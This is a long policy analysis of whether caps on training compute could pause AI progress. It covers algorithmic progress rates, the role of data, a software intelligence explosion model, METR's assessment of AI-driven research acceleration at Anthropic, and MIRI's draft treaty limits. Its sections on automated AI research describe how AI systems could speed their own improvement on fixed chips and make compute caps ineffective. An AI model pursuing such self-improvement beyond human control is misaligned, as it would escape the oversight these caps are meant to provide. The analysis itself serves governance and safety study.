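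*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works backwards from the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates how much of the growth in that length came from larger training runs and attributes the rest to algorithms, which gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes improvements after pretraining, is 10x a year.

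| Estimate | What it tracks | Times per year (range) | OOMs per year (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 0.48 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks | 3.5 (1.9 to 37) | 0.54 (0.3 to 1.6) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) | 0.78 (0 to 1.7) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
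| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each level | 16 | 1.2 |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each level | 60 | 1.8 |

Scher's overall view, which takes other evidence into account, is 20 times a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that imply halving times of six to eight months, but these similar numbers don't necessarily confirm one another. One source measured training compute, another measured the cost of running models, and the third was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

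### Why catching up is faster

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, in which developers reproduce an old capability with less compute, from frontier progress, in which better algorithms produce capabilities that no model had before. His figure of 16- to 60-fold a year applies only to catch-up progress.

A follower knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also save a great deal of compute through distillation, which uses the leader's model as a teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation is much less useful for surpassing every existing model, because there is no better model to learn from.

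Ho and colleagues' main estimate excludes models known to be distilled. Scher included them, arguing that future developers will use existing models. Both choices are sensible because the two estimates measure different things.

Scher's method may overstate even how fast later models catch up. Newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, so they use less compute in training but more each time they run. The critic who raised these points still thought threefold a year was too low. He expected the least compute needed to reach one high score to fall about 13-fold in a year, while Scher expected it to fall 20-fold. Both predictions were for September 2026, so others can now check them if the index still scores models in the same way.

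During a pause, the frontier rate determines how fast developers under a cap approach a danger level that nobody has reached. The catch-up rate matters more if a system at that level already exists, perhaps inside one company, or if governments set the cap below the largest past runs. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the cap is 10²⁵. At a catch-up rate of 16 to 60 times a year, developers under the cap would match that model in 7 to 10 months. They would do so partly by training on its outputs, so restricting access to the strongest models could slow them down. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly stopped OpenAI's employees from using Claude. Once developers had matched the best model, they would have no stronger one to learn from and would continue at the frontier rate.

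### How much comes from better data

Training methods do not seem to have changed enough to explain the fastest rates of improvement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly improvement would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks are fairly similar in design.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes most of the difference to data. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but now they filter heavily, generate synthetic text and choose material suited to the tasks they care about. Millidge adds that changes to the algorithms themselves have recently begun to contribute more, for example in reinforcement learning.

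In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

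Multiplying those two gains gives 44, but changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. Efficiency gains evidently overlap, so multiplying separate results can overstate progress. The joint rate is 0.2 OOMs a year, far below the other estimates. Patel and Han give several reasons, including the small size of their runs, their choice of recipes, texts and benchmarks, and gains they did not count, such as those from better tokenizers.

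This result might not hold for frontier models. A small model can store little of its training data, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected text, whereas a large one can still learn from mediocre text. Better training recipes often made large runs possible by keeping training stable, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. Filtering is also limited by the amount of good text on the web.

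Data matters for a pause because a cap on training runs does not stop anyone from improving their data. If better data helps small models most, it would help developers under a low cap more than those running the largest training runs.

### Gains that need large models

The advantage of a better architecture may grow with training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In small training runs, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. The advantage grew because the transformer improved more with each tenfold increase in compute.

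The paper extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimates a total improvement of about 3,360 times since 2012. Two changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers, a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data, a factor of 3.7. All the other changes it considers, such as better optimisers, together add a factor of only 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total improvement might be just 20 times.

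Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from scaling up a few good ideas. If developers trained the same modern transformer design with more compute each year, it would appear to improve by 63% a year, or 0.21 OOMs, relative to an LSTM, according to the paper's extrapolation. It would show no improvement relative to a simpler transformer, because its twofold advantage stays constant. If training runs were capped at the size of today's largest, developers would keep their existing advantage, but this apparent yearly improvement would stop. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on years of rapid scaling could then be too high for a pause.

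A cap might also hide good ideas, because a method that pays off only in large models can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, according to a remark Epoch AI reports from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. Researchers who can't run the large test may pursue the wrong ideas.

But the evidence for scale dependence has weaknesses. The paper's models had at most 29 million parameters, so it extrapolates over several orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes become large errors in the totals. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. Ho also points out that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which bigger runs cannot explain. He thinks better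 data is a more likely cause.

Anthropic's experience supports him. If models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, as the company says, developers are still finding improvements that do not need much larger training runs. Scale dependence is a good reason to expect slower progress under a very low cap, but a weaker one under a cap near the current frontier, where the most valuable known methods already work.

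### Whether a cap slows the search

Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates how much compute the original paper's experiments used for each innovation, how powerful the hardware was, and which innovations would have been possible under various limits.

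About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett examined could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. About half could also have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. Nine needed hardly any FLOP because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers did not have to train whole models to test them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

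A few ideas matter far more than the rest, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. But the GPT-2 limit would have allowed the most valuable idea of the period, the transformer, which took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, around a fiftieth of the limit. Its full value, however, appeared only when developers built larger models.

Barnett's numbers could be too low, because papers rarely report failed experiments and later tests at larger scale may use much more compute than the original work. They could also be too high for research under a cap, because researchers would try to use less compute and look for ideas that suit small models. The compute used per innovation has grown by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues until 2028, the median innovation that requires real training will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level could slow research noticeably.

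Whitfill and colleagues find a stronger effect, mainly because their assumptions build it in. In their basic model, progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so experiments must keep growing to sustain a steady rate of improvement. If growth in research compute halves, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete also halves. When they add human researchers to the model, that growth falls by about 45%.

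Under the basic model, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI projects. The supporting experiment covers only two model families, and the basic model assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more chips.

The version with human researchers can show why it matters what a pause restricts. In the long run, it gives

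OOMs of algorithmic progress a year = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth in experiment compute + 0.67 × growth in staff)

with both growth rates in OOMs a year. The coefficients are estimates for OpenAI. Suppose that staff grow 1.6 times a year, as they have at OpenAI, and that experiment compute grows 4.1 times, the historical rate for training runs of notable models. The calculation then gives:

| What the pause freezes | OOMs a year | Times a year |
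|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the largest run | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| All research compute | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| All research compute and the number of staff | 0 | 1 |

These are eventual rates, and progress would slow towards them gradually. The first figure is lower than most of the measured rates, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the exact values. Freezing all research compute removes about 60% of the progress, whereas capping the largest run removes none in this model, because experiments continue to grow.

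Barnett's limits apply to all the compute a researcher uses, but most proposed caps apply to one training run at a time. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only about a tenth of a developer's research compute. A cap on single runs would not limit the rest, and might free more chips for experiments. Setting aside AI systems that do the research themselves, frontier progress under such a cap would more plausibly continue at 0.3 to 1 OOM a year than at the 1.2 to 1.8 OOM a year that Scher measured for catching up.

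### Gains that a limit on pretraining misses

Some of the largest recent improvements came after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on mathematics and science benchmarks as conventional models would gain from ten times the training compute. Earlier techniques, such as giving a model tools or better prompts, usually each helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have on the tasks where they worked. One cannot simply multiply these figures, because a technique that helps with mathematics may do nothing for writing.

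OpenAI may have relied on such gains for a year and a half. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but pretraining loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, which is consistent with the report. If the report is true, a ban on all new pretraining from May 2024 would still have allowed each of those models.

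A cap could count reinforcement learning along with pretraining, but inspectors might struggle to enforce it. In much of reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks, which uses chips much as serving customers does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them, so that the groups can produce text but cannot efficiently train a large model together. The paper focuses on pretraining but acknowledges that agreements may later have to cover post-training and running models too.

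Even a cap on all training would not cover long reasoning at the time of use. Such reasoning costs money on every task, which Scher's critic thinks matters for the work people currently pay AI to do. Scher replies that the cost matters less for catastrophic misuse. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Even if longer reasoning raised that a hundredfold, it would hardly deter a well-funded attacker.

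## Whether automated research could cross the gap on existing chips

Better methods might add 0.3 to 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year under a compute cap if people still come up with the ideas, run the experiments and decide what to try next. If AI systems could do all of that, progress might become much faster without any new chips. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next while the hardware stays fixed.

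### How the feedback loop would work

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an AI system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The company runs far more copies of it than there are leading human AI researchers, so research effort multiplies almost at once.

The copies then find better algorithms and data. These let a model of the same ability run with fewer operations, so the same chips support more copies. They also let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model, so each copy does better research. More or better copies then look for further improvements, and the loop repeats.

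Diminishing returns work against this. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

### The condition for acceleration

The balance between the two comes down to one number, r:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Cumulative research effort is all the work that researchers have ever put in. Each time it doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Suppose that the chips are fixed and that doubling efficiency also doubles the research done each month, because twice as many copies fit on the chips. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, and the workforce does that work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

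2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last.

The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. Both cases assume that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Forethought estimates that a doubling has recently taken human researchers about six months.

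| Doubling of software efficiency | Time taken if r = 1.4 | Time taken if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2nd | 0.8 months | 1.3 months |
| 5th | 0.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 10th | 0.2 months | 14.5 months |
| All ten (3 OOMs) | 4.8 months | 4.5 years |

Even in the slow case, where r = 0.7, the first three doublings take only about four months in total, making methods eight times as efficient. Progress falls back to the human pace only around the seventh doubling. An AI workforce could therefore bring a large burst of progress without setting off an explosion.

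The fast case can't continue as calculated, because the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 5.6 months. A shortage of compute for experiments or a limit on software efficiency has to stop it.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For language models, training efficiency has doubled every eight months, but that figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running a model has halved about every four months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought uses a doubling time of about six months for software as a compromise. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

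If research effort grew as fast as OpenAI's staff, by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would double 0.68 times a year. Efficiency doubles twice a year, so r would be about 3.

This calculation attributes all the efficiency gains to the researchers, though they also had many more chips each year. The formula that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted for OpenAI separates the effect of researchers from that of chips. With experiment compute frozen, each doubling of staff brings 0.95 × 0.67 ≈ 0.64 doublings of efficiency, which is below the threshold for an explosion. So two reasonable readings of roughly the same history lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion would happen. Forethought's later simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, allows r to start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6.

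Counting copies also ignores that the researchers get smarter. Forethought argues that new abilities have added far more to AI's usefulness than making old abilities cheaper has. If r is 0.64, progress still accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency is worth more than about 1.6 doublings of research effort. That seems possible when better methods produce both more researchers and better ones, but it is largely a guess how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is worth.

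Outside language models, algorithmic efficiency has improved at very different rates. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and, over a short period, every 25 days for the video game Dota. In computing as a whole, nearly half of the algorithm families that researchers examined barely improved over several decades. Forethought gives most weight to language models because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers, but if those researchers had to invent something very different, the rates in other fields would matter more.

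### Whether researchers would stall without more chips

AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company goes from 1,000 human researchers to a million, mostly automated, on the same hardware, each has a thousandth as much compute to test ideas with. The share would be smaller still because the automated researchers also need chips to run on.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from data on the staff and compute of four AI companies, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the basic model, labour and compute are good substitutes, so a huge AI workforce could make up for a fixed number of chips. The second model accounts for the growth of frontier models, which means a realistic experiment needs more compute each year. In that model, labour and compute are strong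 complements, and extra researchers would soon add very little. Data from four companies isn't enough to show which model is right.

Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In the OpenAI formula, if each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, it produces 0.95 × (0.33 + 0.67) = 0.95 further doublings of efficiency. This is very close to the threshold, so a small error could change the conclusion.

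But the reply applies only to experiments that can be run at a smaller scale. If an idea has to be tested on a tenth of the company's chips because it behaves differently in small models, testing it will still take a tenth of the chips after the algorithms improve. Barnett's finding that about half of 36 pretraining innovations needed no more compute than GPT-2 suggests that many useful experiments are small, though the most valuable ones may not be.

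Training time is another obstacle, since a new generation of AI researchers may take months to train. Forethought expects training to get faster as methods improve. With methods eight times as efficient, a 95-day run could reach the same result in about 12 days. But a developer that used the gain for speed couldn't also use it to make the model more capable. Forethought still thinks both obstacles have plausible workarounds and would slow an explosion without necessarily preventing one.

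### How far software efficiency could rise

Even if r is well above 1, progress must eventually stop. The human brain gives some idea of how far it could go. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a person learns everything they know by age 32 with about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, methods could improve by 3 OOMs before AI learned as efficiently as people do.

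The brain is unlikely to be the limit. It had to grow from a small genome and run on 20 watts, and it can't copy what another brain has learned. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so 10²⁴ FLOP may leave out much of what it took to produce an intelligent adult. In Forethought's simulation, the limit is 6 to 16 OOMs beyond the first system that fully automates AI research. Even the low end is more than the 5 OOMs that Aschenbrenner thinks would lead to superintelligence.

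A limit that far away doesn't mean AI would reach it quickly. The simulation, which allows for returns falling as the limit approaches, gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happening in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of it. Its inputs are judgements, and its estimates apply only once AI has fully automated the research.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

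In July 2026 METR introduced a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. A large speed-up would not necessarily sustain itself. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would be faster than before but would not keep accelerating.

The best evidence on how large the speed-up already is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR did the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The team saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

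Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the speed-up since October 2025 is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

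*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, which fits the suspicion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Infobae reports two more of METR's caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

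METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI's part is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

Anthropic's staff think that AI helps them much more than this. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

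Code output shows a similar gap. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone at least doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. If AI multiplies individual output several times over but the company's progress less than doubles, something else is limiting progress, and compute for experiments is an obvious candidate.

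METR looked for such bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it says it is not confident. Anthropic was also still adding chips, so even if METR is right, its finding doesn't show what would happen to a company that can't add chips, which is the case that matters for a pause.

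Outsiders can't check much of this. METR, which had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions, defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is sensible if the details would help rivals, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence.

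METR published a second review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

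### Evidence from everyday research tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam says he thinks benchmarks badly distort the picture of how well AI does research. He relies on data released by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths when their own staff use it. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

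Estimates based on the ECI are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI, which implies tasks of roughly six to nine hours. Some gap was to be expected, because METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Naam finds a much bigger gap than that.

Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months at an assumed doubling time of four months. Naam's claim about the speed of progress is therefore more important. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario (a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress) would predict.

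Five months is a short period, and success rates at work are hard to interpret. As researchers come to trust AI more, they may give it harder tasks of the same length, so the measured length could stay flat while the AI improves. The data also don't contradict METR's finding, because METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. An assistant that reliably handles 16-minute tasks could speed up a good researcher a lot.

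Naam's data are stronger evidence against the idea that full automation is close. The feedback loop needs AI that can complete a research project without people, and AI that fails a fifth of the time on 15-minute tasks seems far from that. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR's exclusion of training compute doesn't fully rebut this explanation, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

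### AI Futures' forecast

The AI Futures Project drew the opposite conclusion from the same autumn's developments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

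They tried several methods, most of which take METR's estimates or Anthropic's own data as a starting point:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
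| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff report about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, because in that case AI's contribution seems to have been growing more slowly.

For the step to superintelligence, the post uses a simple model by Davidson, which gives about a year. That estimate assumes a software explosion is possible, so it is not evidence about whether r is above 1. The post also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Its forecast for the superhuman researcher is during 2027, which suggests that the step from automated AI research to expert-level AI in every field could take only months.

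These dates warrant caution. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply for November. The model was badly wrong, and the February date comes from keeping only its few simulations that happened to match that speed-up. The group looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

Even the starting point of their model, an assumption about how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding, is uncertain. They used to derive it from METR's task lengths, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what task length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which depends on reports like those from Anthropic's Slack polls.

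Mowshowitz accepts that timelines have shortened, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. His caution seems fair, because the evidence comes largely from one year at one company.

### What automated research would do to a pause

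Under a compute cap, the remaining gap shrinks at the human pace as long as people lead the research, but AI assistance already makes that pace less dependable. METR's 1.7-fold speed-up covers progress from both chips and software, but training compute did not start growing faster, so software must account for the whole increase. If each used to contribute half of the progress, software progress must now be 2.4 times as fast as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). Multiplying the human pace under a cap by 2.4 gives roughly 0.7 to 2.4 OOMs a year. The true rate could well be lower, because Anthropic achieved its speed-up with a growing stock of chips.

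Once AI can do research without people, a cap on training runs may fail even if everyone obeys it, because a developer could use its idle chips to run finished models as researchers without any training run exceeding the cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make a similar point about Pachocki's idea of limiting pretraining loss. They find it plausible that further reinforcement learning and other post-training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build even smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the limit but would add restrictions on algorithmic research.

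Forethought likewise expects compute-based measures to go out of date quickly in a software explosion, and recommends monitoring companies' research and the models they use internally. This is much more intrusive than counting the FLOP in large training runs, because inspectors would have to find out what the models are working on. A pause that begins before AI can automate research would not need most of this monitoring, provided the cap also keeps developers from reaching that capability through post-training.

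## How long a cap on training compute would hold

Even if everyone obeys a compute cap, it fails once a permitted run is large enough to reach the danger level. How soon that happens depends on how far the cap starts below the compute needed to reach that level, and on how fast algorithms improve.

### The life of a cap

Suppose that reaching the danger level takes D FLOP with today's methods, the rules leave A FLOP available, and methods improve by r orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. After t years the danger level takes only D × 10^(−rt) FLOP. The cap fails when this has dropped to A, which gives

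years = log₁₀ (D ÷ A) ÷ r

The logarithm is the margin in OOMs. For A, take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the strictest proposal discussed below would leave unmonitored. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second. In a year at 40% utilisation, the cluster supplies

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

| FLOP needed today for the danger level | Margin | Years at 3x a year | Years at 6x a year | Years at 60x a year |
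|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 3.7 OOMs | 7.8 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.7 OOMs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Both danger levels are assumptions, and nobody knows the true level. A tenfold error in the danger level changes how long the cap would hold by 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, and by about seven months if it is sixtyfold. The assumed rate of progress matters more. Threefold and sixfold are central estimates, whereas sixtyfold is a high estimate of the catch-up rate and is most appropriate if a dangerous model already exists.

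The formula also assumes that methods improve steadily and that the improvements work in small training runs. If the best new methods work only in large models, the cap will last longer than the table shows. It will fail sooner if AI takes over more of the research. AI-assisted research might bring 0.7 to 2.4 OOMs of improvement a year, which would use up a margin of 3.7 OOMs in 1.5 to 5.3 years.

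Assuming a year-long run is also a simplification. A longer run does more arithmetic, but it usually keeps the methods it started with, and somebody who starts later can use better ones. The best length is 1 ÷ ln(yearly improvement) years, which is 11 months for threefold improvement, 7 months for sixfold and 3 months for sixtyfold. The table gives the date when a year-long run could start, so the dangerous model would appear a year later.

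The most serious omission is probably the models that already exist. Someone who starts from one benefits from all the compute used to train it, and has to supply only the further training needed to reach the danger level. A cap has to limit that further training separately, and much more tightly than training from scratch.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a full draft treaty built around a low cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. The main limits are:

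| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
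| Research on better general-purpose training methods, decentralised training or more efficient AI chips | Monitored or banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They expected any model trained below the limit with the methods of the time to be safe, and they wanted some buffer in case those methods improved.

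The limit is lower for existing models because building on a finished model gives developers a head start. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those models, but they may be able to stop large modifications.

The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would exceed it by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed, so their cluster supplies 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year instead of 2 × 10²³. With threefold progress a year, the cap would then hold for about ten months less.

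The cluster limit is much weaker against further training of existing models. On the same assumptions, an unmonitored cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. The draft relies on its research ban, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to make up for this weakness.

Algorithmic progress has already reduced the buffer. If algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves what took 4 × 10²⁴ to 11 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. Such a run could therefore match or beat DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute was above the limit when MIRI chose it.

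Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is at most 100 times MIRI's limit. Developers under the cap would match those models in about four years if progress were threefold a year, or in 13 to 20 months at the catch-up rates that Scher estimated elsewhere. The approved list could slow this down a lot, because inspectors could keep newer methods out of the larger legal runs, though not out of runs on unmonitored clusters.

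### Why the limit has to fall

To hold the margin constant, governments have to lower their limits as fast as methods improve. The table starts from MIRI's numbers:

| Years after the start | Training limit at 3x a year | Cluster limit at 3x a year | Training limit at 6x a year | Cluster limit at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
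| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.002 |

By the third year a single H100 exceeds the cluster limit, and soon ordinary consumer hardware does too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as training.

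Governments don't have to follow this schedule from the first day. If the margin is 3.7 OOMs, they can lose some of it and lower the limits later. But they don't know the margin, so if they wait, they are relying on the danger level being far away.

Each halving of the cluster limit also adds only 0.3 OOMs to the margin, or about eight months if progress is threefold a year, five months at sixfold and two at sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the limit to eight H100s if necessary, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

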